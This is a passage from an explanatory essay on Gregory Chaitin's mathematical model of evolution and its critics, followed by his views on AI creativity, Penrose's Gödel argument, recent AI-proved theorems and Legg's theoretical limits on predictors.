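The middle result is the important one for Chaitin because it shows that random changes can build on one another. He had not managed to prove this in an earlier version, in which mutations changed, deleted or inserted a few neighbouring bits. The result gives only an upper limit on the time random evolution takes, and Chaitin did not prove that it must be slower than evolution with mutations he chooses himself.

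In a second model, Chaitin tried to show that evolution produces layered structure like that of living things. Its organisms compute functions in a simple programming language whose only means of repetition is a loop, and organisms whose functions grow faster are fitter. Loops can contain other loops, and deeper nesting allows faster growth. For example, computing 2x takes one level of looping and computing 2 to the power x takes two. Chaitin proved that the depth of nesting keeps increasing. However, his proof relies on a mutation that measures an organism's depth and replaces the organism with a deeper one, so the tendency to build layers is already built into the mutation.

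### What the model assumes

The oracle is the largest departure from biology. Chaitin acknowledged in 2010 that the model's creativity ultimately comes from it. Mutations produce new bounds on Ω, but only the oracle can determine which ones are too high, and each answer provides at most one bit. No physical process is known to answer such questions in general.

Chaitin's wife Virginia Chaitin, a philosopher of science, replies that the oracle corresponds to the environment in Darwinian evolution, because new information enters through it. Gregory Chaitin adopted this reply in his 2023 book and called the oracle an asset. The reply is a reasonable defence of an outside source of information, since real environments determine which organisms survive, but it does not explain why that source should be able to solve the halting problem. It also fits badly with a later chapter of the same book,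 which says that evolution in the model comes from "intrinsic, endogenous creativity", not from adaptation to the environment.

Felipe Abrahão, a former student of Chaitin's, studied the same kind of evolution among programs with limited running time. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports his proof that n bits of complexity, measured with the time limit, still take about n² mutations, apart from logarithmic factors. With a time limit, one can find out whether a program finishes by running it until its time is up. The roughly quadratic rate therefore does not depend on an uncomputable oracle, although the target is no longer the Busy Beaver function.

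The model also has no population, so nothing reproduces or competes. Chaitin deliberately simplified evolution to a random walk that he could analyse. His choice of mutations matters more to the result. The mutations in his proof run the organism, take the integer it computes, and use that integer to write a new program, which inherits nothing else from the old one. Chaitin asked how sophisticated mutations in real organisms can be. He suggested that the change from single cells to multicellular life resembled turning a main program into a subroutine, which would be a fairly high-level mutation. This analogy does not show that DNA can undergo arbitrary algorithmic changes.

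Winston Ewert, William Dembski and Robert Marks criticized the model in the journal *BIO-Complexity*. Evolution News and Views' *BIO-Complexity Paper* (2014), an article on a site that supports intelligent design, quotes them at length. They objected that programs in the model can be any length and run for any amount of time. The criticism is fair because Chaitin's growth rates count attempted mutations but not the computing time each one takes. The article adds that evolution in the model can never get stuck, because a single mutation can turn any program into any other.

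Ewert, Dembski and Marks also called the oracle a source of "active information", their term for outside knowledge that helps a search succeed. Chaitin agrees that the oracle supplies the information. But they concluded that only a designer can provide information of this kind, and in *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017) they extended the claim to all current models of evolution. The conclusion does not follow, because although Chaitin put the oracle into his model, a natural environment can favour some organisms over others without anyone having designed it to.

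### Simulations without an oracle

In *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017) tested a version that a computer can run. They replaced the endless search for larger integers with a fixed target, an 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 grid of 0s and 1s. Each run began with a random grid. A mutation could change one cell or a few, and the program accepted it if the new grid differed from the target in fewer cells. A run counted as an extinction if a long series of attempts (2,500 for the smaller grids) brought no improvement.

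The experiment compared two ways of choosing mutations. One gave every possible new grid the same probability, and the other favoured grids with low program-size complexity. No algorithm can compute this complexity, so the researchers estimated it. They split each grid into small blocks and looked up an estimate for each block, obtained by running many small Turing machines. They then added these estimates, counting each distinct block once and adding a small amount for repeats.

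Three of the 8 × 8 targets represent simple networks of eight points, with a 1 wherever two points are connected. The table shows the average number of attempts over 100 starting grids, with changes of up to two cells and no grid tried twice in the same step.

| Target network | Equal probabilities | Simpler grids favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (every point connected to every other) | 1,828 | 68 |
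| Grid | 1,799 | 820 |
| Star (one point connected to all the others) | 1,812 | 1,027 |

Favouring simple grids made evolution about 27 times as fast for the complete network and roughly twice as fast for the other two. For random targets, evolution tended to be faster with equal probabilities. Both results matched the prediction by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues that a preference for simplicity helps when the target is simple and hinders when it is not.

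They also tried a biological target, a network of signals between proteins that influences cell division and has links to cancer. The preference for simple grids slowed evolution, from an average of 1,223 attempts with equal probabilities to 1,722. They then restricted each mutation to a randomly chosen 4 × 4 block and applied the preference within it. This reduced the average to 979, 1.25 times as fast as with equal probabilities. They argued that the change was realistic because living things are modular. But they introduced it after the original method had failed on this network, so one success is weak evidence that real mutations work this way.

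The preference for simplicity could also trap the program in regular patterns that brought it no closer to the target. When the program was allowed to try the same grid repeatedly, 45 of the 100 runs towards the grid network ended in extinction under this preference, and none did under equal probabilities. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues suggested that a similar persistence of structure might help explain both mass extinctions and bursts of new forms such as the Cambrian explosion, but grids of at most 256 cells are limited evidence for such a large claim.

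The simulations do not test Chaitin's theorem about N² mutations. His target, Ω, is completely random, and evolution reaches it quickly only because the oracle identifies each improvement. In the simulations, the target is fixed and the program can calculate exactly how far away it is. In earlier work with Francisco Hernández-Quiroz, Hernández-Orozco and Zenil had proved that Chaitin's model is open-ended by their formal definition, and that no decidable system with computable dynamics can be open-ended. By that definition, a simulation on an ordinary computer cannot have the unlimited creativity that Chaitin wanted to model.

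## Chaitin's views on artificial intelligence and what his theorems imply for machines

Chaitin has discussed artificial intelligence mostly in conversation. In 2021 he was confident that people would stay ahead of machines in creative work, but by 2023, after the success of neural networks, he thought machines might replace people.

### The Mind Matters interviews

In March and April 2021 the website Mind Matters published five interviews with Chaitin by Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University. Marks directs the site's publisher, the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which is part of the Discovery Institute, an organization best known for promoting intelligent design. The site asks readers to support its coverage of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Marks told Chaitin that the centre uses algorithmic information theory to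 defend the view that people have abilities machines will never have.

Chaitin agreed with much of this. In Mind Matters' *The Chaitin Interview III*, he said that machines might replace people at uninteresting tasks, but that "human beings will always be better at creativity". Marks raised the fear that software will write ever more creative software until it becomes hyper-intelligent. Chaitin replied that brilliant engineers might write an amazing AI program, "but the AI software doesn't rewrite itself". He also said that proof-checking programs were improving, but "these computers are not doing wonderful new mathematics".

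Chaitin's example of a genuine AI was WolframAlpha, a question-answering system from his friend Stephen Wolfram. He considered it powerful but not creative, because a large team had extended it by hand. He thought Leonhard Euler and Gauss, who found patterns by doing long calculations, would have achieved far more with such a tool. He also compared computers to steam shovels, arguing that nobody thinks people are worthless because a steam shovel can lift more, and that people can take credit for inventing it.

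Chaitin called Elon Musk "my great hero". He mentioned Musk's worry that AI will get out of control, but showed more interest in Neuralink, Musk's company for connecting brains to computers. He thought that people and computers joined this way could each contribute what they do best, and that people would not feel obsolete.

Chaitin did not always agree with Marks. He quoted a remark he attributed to Turing, that a computer would probably write poetry only another computer would enjoy. When Marks objected that computers cannot enjoy anything, Chaitin answered, "I don't know." In Mind Matters' *Can Mathematics Help Us Understand Consciousness?* he described a theory in which a system that stores and processes n bits has n bits of consciousness, so even a light switch has one bit. Such a theory would not exclude machines, and Chaitin found gradual differences of this kind more plausible than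 a sharp cutoff.

When Marks asked in the fourth interview whether creativity is computable, Chaitin described a paradox: once you know how to do something, doing it is no longer creative, so an algorithm for creativity would not be creative. He thought mathematicians might prove theorems about creativity, but that no theory could supply a recipe for it. The site headlined this part of the interview "Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable", which is not how Chaitin put it. The headline follows from his remarks only if the paradox is a fact about minds and not just about the word "creative".

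### A different tone in 2023

In "Transhumanism or Posthumanism?", the last chapter of *Philosophical Mathematics*, Chaitin distinguishes "Algorithms 1.0", which people write in programming languages, from "Algorithms 2.0", which neural networks embody. His own work had dealt with the first kind, and he called the move to the second a "momentous paradigm shift". Minsky used to provoke people by saying that humans are a carbon-based life form creating a silicon-based one to replace them. Chaitin wrote that the success of neural networks had made this "a real possibility". He also wondered whether artificial super-intelligences might one day answer his own questions about incompleteness.

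Chaitin was now less sure that people would understand what machines discovered. Musk had announced that his new company, xAI, would try to understand the true nature of the universe. Chaitin asked whether anyone would be able to follow the answer if it succeeded. He said it might be like lecturing an ant on Goethe's *Faust*. Virginia Chaitin offered a more mathematical comparison, to a mind with one oracle trying to understand the thoughts of a mind with a stronger one.

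The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a neural network is a program on an ordinary computer, not an oracle. Given enough time and paper, a person could carry out every step of its calculation. In practice the calculation is far too long, and people may not find a shorter explanation of the result.

Chaitin ended the chapter by asking whether Neuralink might lead to symbiosis instead of replacement, and left the reader to decide. His reading list pairs Marks's *Non-Computable You* (2022), on what AI will supposedly never do, with Mo Gawdat's *Scary Smart* (2021), on how to save the world from it. He did not propose any policy or estimate the risk.

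### Is programmed creativity a contradiction?

"Creativity is what we don't know how to do," Chaitin told Marks. If programmers automate a creative task, it becomes mechanical, and what counts as creative shifts to tasks they can't yet automate. Chaitin compared this paradox to that of the first uninteresting number, which is interesting because it is the first.

This is a definition, not a finding. It makes whether a work is creative depend on what people know about how it was made, so the answer can change even if the work doesn't. The definition also applies to people. Ramanujan said that a goddess wrote equations on his tongue while he slept, and Chaitin treats him as a supreme example of mathematical creativity. If neuroscientists worked out exactly how Ramanujan found his formulas, this definition would no longer count him as creative, which few people would accept.

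The argument also fails to distinguish between knowing how to train a neural network and knowing how to prove the theorems it proves. Engineers can know how to train the network without knowing how to prove those theorems. Chaitin's point fits software like WolframAlpha better, because people designed its abilities one by one.

He supported the paradox by analogy with random strings. He can prove that most long strings are random but cannot be certain that any particular one is. He suggested that, similarly, there could be theorems about creativity without a way to produce it. But coin flips easily produce random strings, even though no one can prove that a particular long string is random. The analogy therefore suggests that no general method can certify creativity, which is compatible with machines being creative. A fixed program with no input cannot print a string much more complex than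 itself, but language models take in new text and usually choose their words partly at random.

Chaitin's own model of evolution also counts against a strict reading, because in it he credits programs with creativity that requires an oracle but not a human being.

Marks preferred the Lovelace test, which he credited to the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord. In Marks's paraphrase, a program is creative if and only if it does something outside the intent or explanation of its programmer. He believed in 2021 that no program had passed. Unlike Chaitin's definition, the test allows for creative software. But it too depends on what people can explain, so a program might pass today and fail once its programmer understood it better.

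A case from 2026 shows how much the wording of the test matters. Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve number 1196 of the problems collected by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Nature reported that the solution used a strategy that surprised specialists. OpenAI built ChatGPT to solve problems, but presumably nobody there had this strategy in mind. If a program fails the test only when its programmers intended the particular strategy or can explain it, ChatGPT probably passed. If a program also fails when they can say only that training on a lot of mathematics made it good at mathematics, ChatGPT failed. But then it is hard to see how any program could pass, or any student whose teachers could say the same.

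### Does incompleteness separate people from machines?

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human understanding is not computable. Suppose that a formal theory F captures everything a mathematician can prove. Gödel's method produces a statement that F cannot prove if F is consistent. The mathematician, however, can see that the statement is true, so F did not capture everything. Penrose looked for the source of human understanding in quantum effects in the brain. Chaitin once asked him whether he really believed that people have a divine spark that computers lack. Penrose answered "Not at all," and seemed a little annoyed by the question.

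Marks (2026) says his arguments echo Penrose's. In a letter offering lectures on the subject, he writes that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding". He compares this limit to the impossibility of perpetual motion and of trisecting every angle with compass and straightedge. But these impossibilities apply to people as well as machines, and trisection becomes possible with a marked ruler. To separate people from machines, Marks would need a task that a person can do and no machine can.

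Gödel's theorem does not show that mathematicians can do something machines cannot. The mathematician in Penrose's argument knows that the Gödel statement of a formal theory F is true only if she knows that F is consistent. A machine can also prove that the statement is true if F is consistent. To go further, she would have to know which theory describes her own reasoning and that this theory is consistent. If her reasoning does follow some enormous program, she may be unable to know either. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* quotes Gödel as saying that "no person will ever learn his theory", and supports this even for a world with deterministic, computable laws. It argues that a method for always predicting computations faster than they run would itself be a computation, so it would end up outrunning the fastest possible program, which is impossible.

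Chaitin's theorem leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a program of n bits could generate every mathematical statement that a person will ever prove, and that all of them are true. The person could then never prove that any particular string has complexity much greater than n. This holds whether neurons or transistors do the reasoning. One can escape the argument by denying that any program could generate the person's output, but Penrose set out to prove that claim, so he cannot assume it.

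People get past the limits of a theory by learning new things and adopting new axioms, and machines can do the same. An AI system that reads papers, runs experiments or accepts an additional axiom is no longer working from the theory it started with, so the old limit no longer applies. But the new information has to come from somewhere. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland proved in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that no small program can create information about unseen data out of nothing, even if it uses randomness. An engineer can give an AI system everything she knows, but if physical processes are computable, she cannot create additional useful information any more than the system can.

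In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that most experts think Penrose was wrong. He also notes that Penrose, like Douglas Hofstadter in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, expected self-reference to decide whether AI would succeed. Yet engineers built systems that outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks without building in any self-reference, and these systems can still discuss Gödel's theorem and themselves. This refutes the prediction that machines would fail at intellectual work for lack of some Gödelian ingredient, but not Penrose's claim about consciousness or understanding.

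### What the AI results of 2026 change

Chaitin's remark about "wonderful new mathematics" was reasonable in 2021 but is now out of date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which held that among any n points in a plane, only slightly more than n pairs can be exactly one unit apart. The model showed that some arrangements have many more. In *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, Kucharski quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture in July. That conjecture, open since 1939, concerns when a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse.

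Larger results followed. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix, a number similar to its determinant, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size. On 4 December OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed spaces that can be matched to the four-dimensional sphere by bending and stretching, but not smoothly.

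Before these November and December results, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That is no longer plausible for solving problems already stated. Whether AI can pose equally good problems is less clear. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Häggström recalls a colleague's claim that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Chaitin's definition has the same effect, since its standard for creativity changes whenever a machine meets it.

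Chaitin's prediction that people will "always" be better than machines at creativity has lost much of its support in mathematics. The new proofs do not settle it, though, because finding good questions is still a real ability, and solving old ones is weak evidence of it. The proofs are also not evidence about art.

His statement that AI software does not rewrite itself is also out of date. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code for developing later models. People still decide what to build and when to release it, so the software does not yet improve itself on its own. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that to improve itself, a system needs not only many candidate changes but also a standard that does not come from its own output, such as an experiment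 or a proof checker. Chaitin had mentioned proof checkers in 2021 to show how little computers contributed, but they now let a machine test its own attempts at a proof without a person judging each one.

None of the 2026 proofs conflicts with Chaitin's theorems. The theorems limit what can be proved from given axioms, and the new results follow from accepted axioms. The proofs also don't settle who will choose the next axioms. A program could propose axioms and rank them by their consequences, much as Gödel suggested mathematicians should. It could not guarantee in general that its choices were true, but neither can mathematicians. Mathematicians may still want to choose the axioms themselves. Quanta Magazine quotes Akshay Venkatesh, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who expects mechanical reasoning to change "not only how we do mathematics, but what it is".

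### Powerful predictors and the limits of proof

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a theorem in Chaitin's style that applies directly to learning machines. Solomonoff induction is simple to define but uncomputable, and Legg asked whether a computable method could be both simple and similarly powerful.

His predictors are programs that read the first bits of an infinite sequence and guess the next one. A predictor p learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may use unlimited time and memory. Legg first showed how to defeat any predictor with a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts:

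x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

For example, if p first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the previous bit will repeat, the sequence is 101010…, and p is wrong every time. Generating the sequence takes only p and a few instructions for flipping its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.

Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats it must have complexity greater than n, so the predictor must have a complexity of at least about n. A simple program can learn some very complex sequences, such as a million random bits followed by zeros forever, but it cannot learn all the sequences up to a high level of complexity.

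Predictors with this power exist, and they need only slightly more than n bits. One of them contains the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all the short programs until that many have printed enough bits, then copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. The number plays the same role as the count of halting programs Chaitin used to identify elegant programs.

Legg then adapted Chaitin's incompleteness proof. In his version, the program searches a theory's theorems for one stating that a particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and prints that predictor. For large n, the search program is much shorter than n bits, but the predictor must have a complexity of at least about n, so the theory has no such theorem. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of theory and programming language, the limit is at about n = 1,000. He concluded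 that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The results extend to agents that learn from rewards, because these agents have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. Legg also proved that one simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program generates the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. So the sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. The simple predictor is far too slow to use, and Legg left open what happens when both the predictor and the program generating the sequence have realistic time limits. The theorem also does not rule out proving other things about a learning system, such as that it never takes a particular action.

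Work in 2025 and 2026 has returned to these questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar construction to show that, for any list of language models that a program can generate, every model on the list answers some query wrongly. This holds for any architecture or training method, but it does not show how often people would ask such a query. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a computable predictor can do infinitely worse than an opponent that takes about as long to run and confidently predicts the opposite. If the opponent is added to the predictor's repertoire, a new opponent can outperform the expanded predictor.

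Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measured how much error approximating Solomonoff induction can add. Let η be the approximation's extra prediction loss, in bits, on data from the ideal mixture of environments. Averaged over environments by their weight in the mixture, the extra error is at most about η, but in a single environment of complexity K it can reach about η × 2^K. If η is 0.001 and K is 30, then, ignoring constants, the average is at most about 0.001 and the worst case is about a million. The worst cases arise when a predictor guesses at random in situations to which the ideal mixture assigns very low probability, which hardly affects its average score. A predictor can therefore do well on common tasks and very poorly on a rare one.

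Researchers disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that leading systems roughly do. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) finds no general mathematical equivalence between Solomonoff's method and transformers, the networks behind most language models. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 models with up to 35 billion parameters on sequences of digits from 177,591 programs. They compared each model with a simple code that ignores program complexity. A mixture that gave this code a tenth of its weight could never fall more than log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. This is good evidence that these models do not closely match Solomonoff induction, but they are much smaller than the leading ones.

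*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Legg's. Negative theorems about prediction hold exactly, but approximations can often perform very well with far fewer resources, so forecasts of what AI will be able to do may have to start from experiments.
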